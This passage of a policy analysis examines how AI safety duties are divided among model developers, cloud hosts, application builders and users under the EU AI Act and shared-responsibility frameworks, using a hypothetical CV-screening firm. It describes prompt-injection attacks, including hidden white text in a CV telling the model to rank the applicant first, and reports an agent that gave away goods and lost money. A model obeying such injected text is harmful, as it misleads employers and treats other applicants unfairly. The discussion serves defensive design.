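Article 25(4) excuses suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement with a high-risk system's provider, but Hartnett (2024) points out in *State of Open* that this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Oddly, the developer of an ordinary open model need not prepare documentation for companies that build on it, yet apparently needs an agreement with each one that builds a high-risk system. The Act's explanation of this rule, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 89*, encourages developers of the exempt components, but not of general-purpose models, to publish documents such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

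A developer may not know who these companies are. Besides setting standard terms for downloads, it could require people to register and state what they plan to build. The Commission allows developers to verify users for reasonable safety and security purposes without losing the exemption, so a developer could probably do some of this. But registration would miss everyone who got the model from somebody else.

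Republishing also makes it harder to identify the supplier. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a compressed copy of Fennick's altered model that it found on a stranger's Hugging Face page. The original developer knows about the training, Fennick knows about the fine-tuning, and the stranger supplied the file. On a literal reading, the company needs its agreement with the stranger, who probably knows the least. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7 percent of downloads went to models that, like this one, were at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

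A company that rents the model from a host has the advantage of a contract with that host. The host could share its own test results, but not facts about the training that the developer never published.

### What altered models keep from the original

The licence is almost the only way for a developer of open weights to limit what strangers do with the model, and the model card is the main way to warn them. Both matter only if the people who publish later versions keep them.

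*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from which others. The stated licence changed in about 15 percent (roughly 48,000) of 320,065 links between a model and its direct descendant, mostly to looser terms. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on an altered version to include the agreement. When the licence changed on a descendant of a Gemma model, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans.

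Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal action. Carelessness may explain some of the licence changes equally well, since a person uploading a model can pick a familiar licence from a list. The study also depends on developers stating which model they started from, so it would miss a firm that didn't.

Developers seem much less likely to keep a model's usage limits when they build it into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, looked for popular models in the code of about 136,000 public software projects. They were able to compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and a project, and judged that the licences conflicted in 35.5 percent of them. When the model had a special machine-learning licence, which often restricts use, the project had a licence of that type in only 0.4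 percent of links.

The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues used the European Commission's compatibility table instead, the figure was 3.2 percent. They argue that the table does not account for the terms of machine-learning licences, many of which require applications to include the original conditions. This is a fair criticism, but many projects may contain only a few lines of code that fetch the model from Hugging Face, and a project that does not redistribute the weights may not have to pass on their licence. The true rate of violations is probably between the two figures.

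Even very simple licence terms often get lost as models are passed on. The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use but require people who redistribute the work to keep the licence text and any copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models under such licences and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models with complete notices, only 5.75 percent kept them. A missing copyright notice is not itself a safety problem, but a safety warning in the same files could easily be lost too.

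Laufer and colleagues found that a descendant's model card was also shorter, on average about half the length of its parent's, and that about 30 percent of descendants had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Many original models have little documentation to begin with. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which training datasets were disclosed for 14 percent of the models and any information about bias was given for 18 percent.

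The length of a model card is only a rough guide to how much safety information it contains, and a long card can mislead. If Fennick copied the original developer's safety results into the card for its altered model, readers would probably assume that the new model refuses as many dangerous requests as the old one did. Fennick's fine-tuning may have changed how often the model refuses, and a blank card would at least give readers a reason to run their own tests.

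## Shared responsibility in cloud computing, and its use for AI

Cloud computing faced a similar problem well before the AI Act. When a company runs its software on rented machines, neither the company nor the machines' owner can secure everything alone. Cloud suppliers therefore use the shared-responsibility model, which lists security tasks and who does each one. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the model "a highly relevant blueprint" for AI, and several companies and industry groups have published AI versions.

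Under the shared responsibility model, whoever runs a component is responsible for the tasks that go with it. A firm that runs three components has the tasks for all three, however the law classifies the firm. This could suit a firm like Fennick, which has a lot of control over the weights it altered but probably has no legal role for them under the AI Act.

### Where the line falls

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that divides each machine among customers. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they put there.

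Customers' share of the responsibility depends on what they rent. The industry distinguishes infrastructure as a service (rented machines), platform as a service (the customer brings an application and the supplier runs everything beneath it) and software as a service (a finished product). The table combines AWS's account with Microsoft's guidance, which also includes a company's own data centre for comparison.

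| Task | Own data centre | Rented machines | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing buildings and hardware | Customer | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Customer | Supplier | Supplier |
| Securing the application | Customer | Customer | Customer | Supplier, apart from some settings |
| Protecting data, accounts and access | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

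If Fennick rents machines from AWS and sells its screening tool to recruiters as finished software, it has duties as both a customer and a supplier. It has to update the operating system and configure the firewall on the AWS side. It also has to secure the tool, while the recruiters decide which of their staff can see applicants' scores.

AWS also sorts individual controls, meaning safeguards such as locked doors or password rules, by who is responsible for them. Customers "inherit" physical security from AWS and don't have to do anything about it. For the controls AWS calls shared, AWS and the customer each have a separate task. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and customers patch their own software, and neither can rely on the other's work.

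### How auditors check the split

A chart on a supplier's website is weak evidence of how responsibilities are divided. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting the cloud services that federal agencies use, makes suppliers document that division for each security control. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, which describes the rules before June 2026, required each supplier to fill in a customer responsibility matrix. The supplier also had to record where each control came from. FedRAMP's template listed options including the supplier's company-wide practices, the particular system, the customer, and another authorised service.

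Cloud.gov, a hosting service run by the US government, published such a matrix for its website platform. *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022) explains that the matrix marks each basic control as the responsibility of Cloud.gov, the customer or both. AWS has a matrix too. According to the consultancy Elevate, AWS customers typically inherit the controls on physical protection and maintenance, but the split varies by service and changes over time.

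Under FedRAMP guidance, an independent assessor must confirm that customers can inherit the controls the supplier offers them. The agency that uses the service must implement, document and test the controls left to it. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but for a recruitment tool, no outside assessor has to check that the agreement is complete.

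Under FedRAMP, a software company can inherit controls only from an authorised service. If it runs on its own infrastructure, it has to include that infrastructure in its assessment and is responsible for the entire stack. If the same rule applied to AI, Fennick would be responsible for the original training of the model it downloaded as well as its own fine-tuning, because nobody has certified that model. This would be hard for Fennick because it doesn't have the training data.

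FedRAMP replaced its rules in June 2026, and suppliers now keep a record of their security decisions instead of a security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) still requires suppliers on the older certification track to note any control inherited from "another cloud service offering". Because the wording refers to another service, not another company, a firm with two certified services could presumably inherit controls from itself. Suppliers on the older track will switch to the new record during 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP plans to end the older certifications by the end of 2028.

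The new rules make it easier to keep track of subcontractors. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a supplier must explain why it uses each outside resource that could affect federal data, and how it limits the risk. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed these resources for each product. Cursor's customers could have learned from a similar public list for AI products that they were using a model built on Kimi K2.5. Suppliers also remain accountable for information that others prepare for them. FedRAMP (2026) no longer lets assessors submit applications on a supplier's behalf, because the practice had caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

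A responsibility matrix is partly a substitute for access to another system's security plan. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that when one system runs on top of another, no matrix is needed if the upper system's owner can read the lower system's security plan in a standard machine-readable format. NIST prefers this approach to a matrix. A firm that owns both systems could do this easily, provided its teams let each other see their plans.

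Private companies more often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report lists "complementary user entity controls", the safeguards that customers must have for the supplier's controls to work. A typical one is closing the accounts of employees who leave.

A supplier that relies on a subcontractor can choose whether the report covers the subcontractor's controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines those controls as well. Under the carve-out method, the report leaves them out and lists the controls the supplier assumes the subcontractor has, so a careful customer has to get the subcontractor's own report. Fennick would probably carve out AWS. If Fennick owned the machines, it would have no subcontractor to carve out, but it would still decide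 which system the report covers. The original model developer doesn't fit either method well, because it published a file and provides no continuing service to Fennick.

### Versions for AI

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers. The platform layer includes the machines, the training data and the model's weights. The application layer is the product built on the model, including its connections to other data and software. The usage layer is what people do with the product. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for securing it.

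Microsoft runs both the platform and the application for its Copilot assistant. A customer that builds its own product on Azure's hosted models has to secure that product, and one that brings its own model to rented machines also has to secure the model. In all three cases, the customer trains its users and controls their access. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products like Copilot and leaving custom models to organisations with deep expertise. This advice is sensible for many companies, but it also favours a product that Microsoft sells.

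Microsoft's version works best when one company both supplies and runs the model. It has no separate role for a developer that publishes weights but takes no part in running them.

AWS's *Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts projects into five groups by how much the customer builds, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. Fennick would be in the fourth group, for fine-tuned models. The matrix helps customers see what they need to consider, but it is less useful for dividing tasks between companies. Google's Secure AI Framework assigns controls to "model creators", "model consumers" or both. Fennick consumes one model to create another, so it would presumably need both sets of controls.

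The most detailed version comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) argues that existing three-layer models do not cover training data or sector-specific rules, and uses five layers instead: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It gives the main parties roughly these tasks:

- **Model maker:** check the training data, test the model's safety and publish its known weaknesses.
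- **Application builder:** control what the model can reach, check inputs and filter outputs.
- **Organisation using the product:** classify its data, set rules for use and train its staff.

For agents, the division depends on how autonomous the agent is. If a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent is accountable for what it does. If the agent carries out whole plans that a person has approved, or works under supervision, the application builder is accountable. For the most autonomous agents, the builder shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform.

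CoSAI's central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own charts do not always follow this. One chart, which lists the evidence required for each layer, names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Another describes every layer of a system on rented machines as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although CoSAI defines "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability and "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer. This may be a drafting mistake, but if a company copied the chart into a contract, it would be unclear who was accountable after an incident.

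### A matrix for Fennick's screening tool

The table applies CoSAI's matrices to the screening tool Fennick sells to recruiters, assuming Fennick rents machines from a cloud company. Fennick counts as an application developer and, because it altered the weights, also as a model provider. The "accountable" party answers for the result but may not do the work. CoSAI's matrices do not include the task in the last row.

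| Task | Original developer | Cloud company | Fennick | Recruiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | Supports | Accountable | Supports | – | One party |
| Safety of the altered model | Accountable | Supports | Accountable | – | **Doubled** |
| Fine-tuning | Accountable | Supports | Accountable; does the work | Supports | **Doubled** |
| Filtering content | Accountable | Supports | Accountable | Does the work | **Doubled** |
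| The tool's safety systems | Supports | Supports | Accountable | Does the work | One party, but the recruiter can do little of the work |
| Training the recruiter's staff | Supports | Supports | Does the work | Accountable | One party |
| Retesting the whole tool when one part changes | – | – | – | – | **Empty** |

The doubled cells depend on whether Fennick is a model provider. CoSAI counts companies that "significantly modify existing models for distribution" as model providers but does not define "significantly". If Fennick's fine-tuning is too small to count, only the original developer is accountable for the altered model. That developer has never seen the model and has no way to find out that it exists, so the cells would assign it duties it could not carry out. The AI Act's one-third threshold raises much the same problem.

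The row on the tool's safety systems shows a different weakness. Recruiters who use finished software can change a few settings, but they can't build its safeguards. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI more sensibly gives that work to the software's supplier.

When Fennick screens its own applicants, it also takes on the duties in the recruiter's column. No one outside the company, except perhaps an applicant, would then notice if it neglected its duties.

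The empty row is the most serious gap, and Fennick is the obvious company to fill it because it assembles the tool. The AI Act partly does so through the assessments it requires of Fennick as the provider. CoSAI's framework has no penalties of its own and leaves consequences to laws and contracts. To make the matrix useful, Fennick would need to write it into its contracts with the cloud company and the recruiters, but it has no contract with the original developer.

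### Why a model is harder to divide into layers

The cloud model works partly because each side can change its own layer without changing the other's. A customer that installs a badly written application on AWS does not weaken the physical security of the data centre. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which is rather like a customer changing the provider's layer.

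CoSAI argues that dividing responsibility by layer can still work. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as instructions, to get a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal data. CoSAI holds the model maker accountable for the model's susceptibility, the cloud company for keeping customers' systems separate, the application builder for input checks and access limits, and the organisation using the chatbot for deciding what data it could reach. In CoSAI's view, accountability then "traces cleanly".

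An applicant could try a similar attack on Fennick's tool by adding a line of white text to their CV telling the model to rank them first. CoSAI's list would help here because each company would have something to check, but the checks might not identify the cause. Fennick's fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to follow text in CVs, and a recruiter's added instructions may have made this worse. The combination could therefore fail even if each part passed its own test.

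An AI system's behaviour also depends on the people using it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is only one example, but it suggests that a supplier's own tests may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave with different users.

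Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separated roles. They think these assumptions may work for conventional AI but break easily for agents. A responsibility matrix depends on much the same assumptions. It can still establish who should investigate a failure, but someone also has to be responsible for testing the parts together.

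### The Capital One breach

Cloud layers are not perfectly separate either. In 2019 an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from storage that Capital One, an American bank, rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, which let the intruder send requests through it to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials. These credentials gave far more access than the firewall needed, so the intruder could list and copy the bank's files.

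Under AWS's model, the bank was responsible for the firewall and the permissions. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Amazon had known about this type of attack and that its competitors had already added a defence. AWS released a better-protected version of the credential service in November 2019, four months after the bank disclosed the breach.

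Both criticisms seem fair. Capital One made the mistake, and the design of AWS's service made it much easier to exploit. A matrix that assigns the firewall to the customer cannot show this, because it lists the credential service separately.

Good figures on how often customers cause breaches by misunderstanding the split are hard to find. People often cite the research firm Gartner's forecast that customers would be at fault in 99 percent of cloud security failures through 2025, but this was not a count of actual failures. The figure also depends on where suppliers draw the line between their own responsibilities and their customers', and Microsoft has acknowledged that the division is not always clear-cut.

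### Do suppliers shift risk to users?

Suppliers write most of these charts, so they can give customers the difficult tasks. Microsoft's general cloud guidance makes customers accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks", although its AI version also makes the platform responsible for filtering malicious inputs. A customer can limit what a chatbot can access, but it can't retrain someone else's model to resist attacks. The take-it-or-leave-it contracts that Cobbe and colleagues describe make an unfair split harder to correct.

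Suppliers can reply that only customers know how they use a product. AWS doesn't know whether a stored file is a press release or a medical record, and Fennick doesn't know whether a recruiter reads every CV or rejects everyone below a certain score. Microsoft adds that organisations running their own data centres often neglect security tasks because they lack resources, and that moving to the cloud lets them hand many of these tasks to a supplier. This is plausible, particularly for small companies, but Microsoft offers no figures and sells cloud services itself.

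The reply is convincing for decisions that depend on the customer's circumstances, but much weaker for default settings, which the supplier chooses and understands best. In April 2023, after many customers had exposed files by accident, AWS began blocking public access to new storage on its S3 service by default. Customers can still make their files public, but they now have to do it deliberately.

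Similarly, since July 2026, FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) has required suppliers to explain what the most important administrator settings do and how they affect security. It also recommends, but does not require, that suppliers start customers on secure settings. Google Cloud uses the term "shared fate" for a provider doing more than the usual split requires, by offering ready-made secure configurations and helping customers get cyber insurance. AI model hosts also set different defaults, as Microsoft and Amazon did with their filters for DeepSeek-R1.

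Fennick could apply this to the hidden text in CVs by having the tool remove it by default and warn recruiters about the risk of turning the removal off. Recruiters would still have to decide how much weight to give a score, but would not each have to discover the attack themselves.

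## Dividing safety duties inside one company or group

Safe default settings protect only against faults that the people choosing them know about. Suppose the engineers who fine-tune Fennick's model discover that it misreads two-column CVs and often misses half of an applicant's work history. The product team could have the tool convert every CV to a single column, but only if it knows about the problem.

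If the engineers worked for a separate supplier, Article 25 would require a written agreement on the information Fennick needs from it. But the article refers to a "third party" that supplies a component, and a company's own engineering department is not a third party. Nothing in the AI Act expressly requires one team to tell another in the same company about a known fault.

### What the Act still requires inside one company

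Fennick cannot meet some of its duties to outsiders unless its teams share what they know. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must identify and reduce the tool's risks. Its instructions must also warn recruiters about known or foreseeable circumstances in which the tool could endanger people's rights. If the engineers don't tell the person writing the instructions about the two-column problem, the instructions will leave it out, and that person's ignorance would hardly be a defense for Fennick.

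Article 17 comes closest to regulating communication between teams. It requires the provider's quality management system to include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Fennick decides what goes into this framework, so it could list job titles without saying who reports faults to whom.

If a company also provides the general-purpose model, it owes its own product team the same information it owes downstream providers. Keeping the model private may not remove this duty. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that whatever stays in-house is outside the Act. Fennick probably doesn't have this duty, because it is probably not the provider of its altered model.

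There is a reasonable case for leaving the rest to the company. An outside supplier may hide a fault to protect a sale or a trade secret. Fennick's engineers have no commercial secrets to keep from their colleagues, and one manager can order both teams to cooperate. Even without a legal duty to share information, a single company could easily do better at it than two companies with a contract.

But teams also have their own targets. If Fennick judges its engineers by whether they deliver a model on time, reporting a fault the week before a release will count against them. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Fennick has more of this evidence than most companies, but the department that has to answer a rejected applicant may not know it exists.

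### Two sister companies

Suppose Fennick's owners split it into Fennick Models, which fine-tunes the model, and Fennick Hiring, which sells the screening tool. The Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person", so each company has its own roles and duties. Fennick Models is now a third party that supplies part of a high-risk system. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the two companies, with no exception for companies in the same group.

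The table compares three arrangements, assuming that the tool runs on a general-purpose model that the supplier trained itself.

| | Unrelated companies | Sister companies | One company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a written agreement required? | Yes | Yes, on the Act's wording | No |
| Who can make the model team disclose a fault? | The customer, through the contract | The parent company, and in theory the customer | Management |
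| Who supervises the provider of the tool? | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Office |

The agreement between sister companies is hard to enforce. Fennick Hiring is unlikely to sue Fennick Models, since the same owners would pay both sides' legal costs. The agreement may be more useful to a regulator, which can ask to see it and check whether Fennick Models supplied what it promised.

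Splitting the company could even make it harder to share information. EU data protection law treats sister companies as separate organisations, so Fennick Hiring would need a legal basis to send applicants' CVs to Fennick Models for an investigation. A single company would still face limits on how its staff could use the CVs, but it wouldn't have to transfer them to another organisation.

### The problem of many hands

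Even a company whose teams share everything may struggle to say who should have prevented a failure. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this as the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harmful result, those closest to the harm may not have made the important decisions, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had faults, the manufacturer had removed hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to ignoring error messages. No single mistake explains the accidents, but she argued that this didn't mean nobody was accountable.

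The problem of many hands can arise even where everyone can see everything, so it differs from the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe, which concerns what a firm can see. At Fennick, one engineer chose the software that extracts text from CVs, another fine-tuned the model, a product manager set the default cut-off, and someone in personnel rejected the applicant whose work history had disappeared. Each of them might have met their own department's standards.

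Engineers' accounts suggest that dividing work into modules encourages this. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). They asked about the responsible AI guidelines that many organisations publish to get engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought that the guidelines' questions were outside their responsibility, or that they lacked the power or ability to address them. They tended to see such work as belonging to whoever came before or after them in the chain, and some of it fell to low-status staff.

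Modular design lets people use a component without understanding how it works inside. An engineer who had to investigate every later use of a text-extraction tool would never finish it. But Widder and Nafus argue that many ethics checklists assume someone can see and control the whole system, when often no one can. They would rather start from each engineer's position in the development process and what that engineer owes to the people whose work comes before and after. For the engineers at Fennick, this might mean telling the product team about the two-column problem without working out every way a recruiter could misuse a score.

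The interviews with 27 people make it less plausible that information will flow freely just because two teams have the same employer, though they can't show how common these attitudes are or whether the attitudes led to any particular accident. When two companies write a contract, someone has to list what the other side needs to know, but a company that builds on its own model may never write that list.

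### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

A company can also set up a safety review and then fail to use it. Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI established the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most advanced models before their first release or their use in a product. In late 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft was preparing a new version of its Bing search engine.

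Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new Bing on users in India in 2022 without the board's approval (Roose, 2024, *New York Times*). Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

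Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald reprinted an early version of the article with this denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed its position. Its spokesman said Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited test) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

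The central claim is well supported because Microsoft confirmed it against its own interest. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards rests mainly on Kokotajlo's account. The board's form at the time is also somewhat unclear, because Microsoft's spokesman said that "a predecessor" of the board had approved the early 2023 release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. He had told them that the joint safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment in India as one of the warning signs that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

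Microsoft and OpenAI were separate companies, but the same failure could easily happen inside one. The two companies had agreed who would review new models, but the product team could apparently start a test without the reviewers' approval, and the reviewers had to learn about it from users. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 in 2024 after its researchers published the model without a required safety test, which suggests that staff could still skip approval two years later.

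A technical block would probably have worked better than a written policy. Fennick could set up its release software so that no new model reaches any user until the reviewer has recorded an approval. The block would need to cover small trials explicitly, because a team under pressure can easily persuade itself that a trial is not a release.

### Four responsibilities in the EU's code of practice

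The EU's most detailed rules on dividing safety work inside a company are in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for providers of models with systemic risk. The code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. Fennick is not one of them, because its altered model falls well short of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but it could still divide its safety work the same way.

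In Commitment 8, companies that sign the code agree to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks. A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council, would normally do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It falls to the executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they can delegate parts of it to their managers.
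- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking their work, including by carrying out risk assessments. This requires an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** means telling the supervisory board whether the whole arrangement is adequate. A head of internal audit could do this, with outside auditors where appropriate.

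A company that follows this pattern as far as its risks warrant is presumed to have met the part of the commitment on assigning responsibilities. It can use other arrangements, but would have to show that they work.

Banks have long used a similar division between the people who take risks, those who monitor the risks and those who audit the result. Its main advantage is that the person checking a product does not lose a bonus if the product is late, while its weakness is that everyone still works for the same chief executive.

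Companies that sign must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". Access to information comes closest to solving the problem of the silent engineers, because an executive who monitors risk for a signatory can cite the commitment when asking the model team for its test results.

Signatories also agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code suggests signs of this, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action. These signs seem more informative than an organisation chart. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had safety procedures but that they rarely slowed anything down.

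In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on how companies should divide the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. Its recommendations are based on the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and on good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends what companies should do first for each part of the commitment and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities.

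The commitment has limited legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that only harmonised technical standards create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to every provider, so the code binds only its signatories.

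The code also concerns models rather than finished systems. Signatories must consider how integrating a model into other software affects its systemic risks, but an unfair CV-screening tool would rarely create risks on that scale. A company could therefore follow Commitment 8 fully for its model and still have nobody responsible for checking how its hiring product treats two-column CVs.

### Assigning the responsibilities at Fennick

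The table shows one way Fennick could extend the four responsibilities to its product and to its own use of the tool. The code lists the same kinds of resources for everyone, so the last column suggests which would matter most for each responsibility at Fennick.

| Responsibility | Who at Fennick | Most important resources |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | One non-executive member of the board | Time, and reports that come directly from the person monitoring the risks |
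| Ownership | The head of engineering for the altered model; the head of product for the screening tool; the head of personnel for Fennick's own hiring | Staff to correct faults, and the authority to delay a release |
| Support and monitoring | A head of risk who runs none of those departments | Computing power for separate tests, and access to the fine-tuning data, the cloud team's logs and the hiring records |
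| Assurance | The full board, once a year, with an outside tester | A budget that the heads of department do not control |

The cloud team has to give the head of risk the logs but does not own a risk here. The head of product should also own retesting the whole tool when one part changes, a task that CoSAI's matrices leave out. Otherwise, the engineers who own the model and the product team that owns the page that ranks applicants could each assume that the other has tested the model and the page together.

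Under this arrangement, the engineers record the two-column problem in a shared register of faults. Before the next release, the head of product has to fix it, warn recruiters or explain why it is harmless. The head of risk checks that every entry has a response and tests a sample of them. The head of personnel sees the same entry and can reconsider applicants whom Fennick itself has already rejected.

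This is a lot of structure for a small company. The code lets smaller firms give oversight to a single board member and have the board carry out the assurance. They also need only one executive to support and monitor risk management, and the code does not repeat for them the rule that this person must not run research or products. Read literally, this would let Fennick's head of product monitor the risks of their own tool. Fennick would do better to give the job to its finance director, even if that person needs help with the technical questions.

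A register also creates evidence. If Fennick records a fault and doesn't fix it, an investigator can prove that the company knew. Keeping written records is still better than relying on conversation, even if some lawyers might prefer to avoid the evidence, partly because the Act requires authorities to consider a company's organisational measures when they set a fine. Without records, the company also depends on the memory of staff who may leave. According to the code's introduction, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost by the time the company learns of it.

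### One supervisor for the model and the system

Regulators have a similar problem. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. If one company makes both, its model team could answer to the AI Office and its product team to a national authority, such as Ireland's, and neither regulator would see everything.

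The July 2026 amendment largely removes this division. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the amended text of the Act, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the two providers belong to the same undertaking. "Undertaking" is the EU's term for a single economic unit, which may consist of several legally separate companies. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives coherence, clarity and effectiveness as its reasons.

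The Act thus treats Fennick Models and Fennick Hiring as two companies when they exchange information and as one when a regulator supervises them. This seems sensible, since including the whole undertaking prevents a group from changing its supervisor just by putting the model in one subsidiary and the product in another. The supervision rule may be harder to apply to joint ventures and large minority shareholdings, where companies can disagree about whether they form one economic unit.

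National or specialised authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system even when one company developed everything:

- AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice
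- systems supplied or used by EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. The Commission designated Bing as one of these search engines in 2023. If Microsoft repeated its Indian test in the EU today, the AI Office would supervise Bing's AI features even though OpenAI is a separate company. The Act's exemption for pre-release testing would not apply, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

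### If Fennick trained its own model

National authorities would currently supervise Fennick's screening tool because another company trained the underlying model. This would change if Fennick trained its own general-purpose model and built the tool on it, because recruitment is not among the exceptions.

| Model behind the tool | Who supervises Fennick | Where Fennick reports serious incidents |
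|---|---|---|
| Another company's model, lightly fine-tuned | National authorities | The authority of each country where an incident occurs |
| A general-purpose model trained by Fennick | AI Office | AI Office |
| A general-purpose model trained by a sister company | AI Office | AI Office |
| A narrow model that Fennick trained only to rank CVs | National authorities | The authority of each country where an incident occurs |
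| Another company's model, retrained past the one-third compute threshold | Probably the AI Office | Probably the AI Office |

The last row is uncertain because supervision under Article 75 depends on who "developed" the model. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that crosses the compute threshold as the provider of the altered model, so it would be odd to say that someone else had developed it. If the firm counts as the developer, the threshold determines both its duties for the model and who supervises the products it builds on that model.

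The AI Office would supervise Fennick as the tool's provider and also as its deployer when Fennick screens its own applicants. It would also supervise a sister company that used the tool. National authorities would still supervise recruiters outside the group. If a Spanish recruiter rejected applicants unlawfully because of a fault in the tool, the Spanish authority would investigate the recruiter and the AI Office would investigate Fennick.

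This means Fennick would send one incident report instead of as many as six. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority of the country where Fennick is based. Article 75 does not expressly require it to inform the country where the incident happened. The Spanish authority should still hear from the recruiter, which has its own duty to report.

A national authority that suspects Fennick of breaking the rules could no longer investigate Fennick itself. It would have to send the AI Office a request with detailed reasons, and could wait up to four months to learn whether the AI Office would act. This is slow if a tool is rejecting people every day. Under the present arrangement, the authority can start on its own, though it may lack information about the model. It can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The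 authority could therefore learn more about the original training than Fennick knows.

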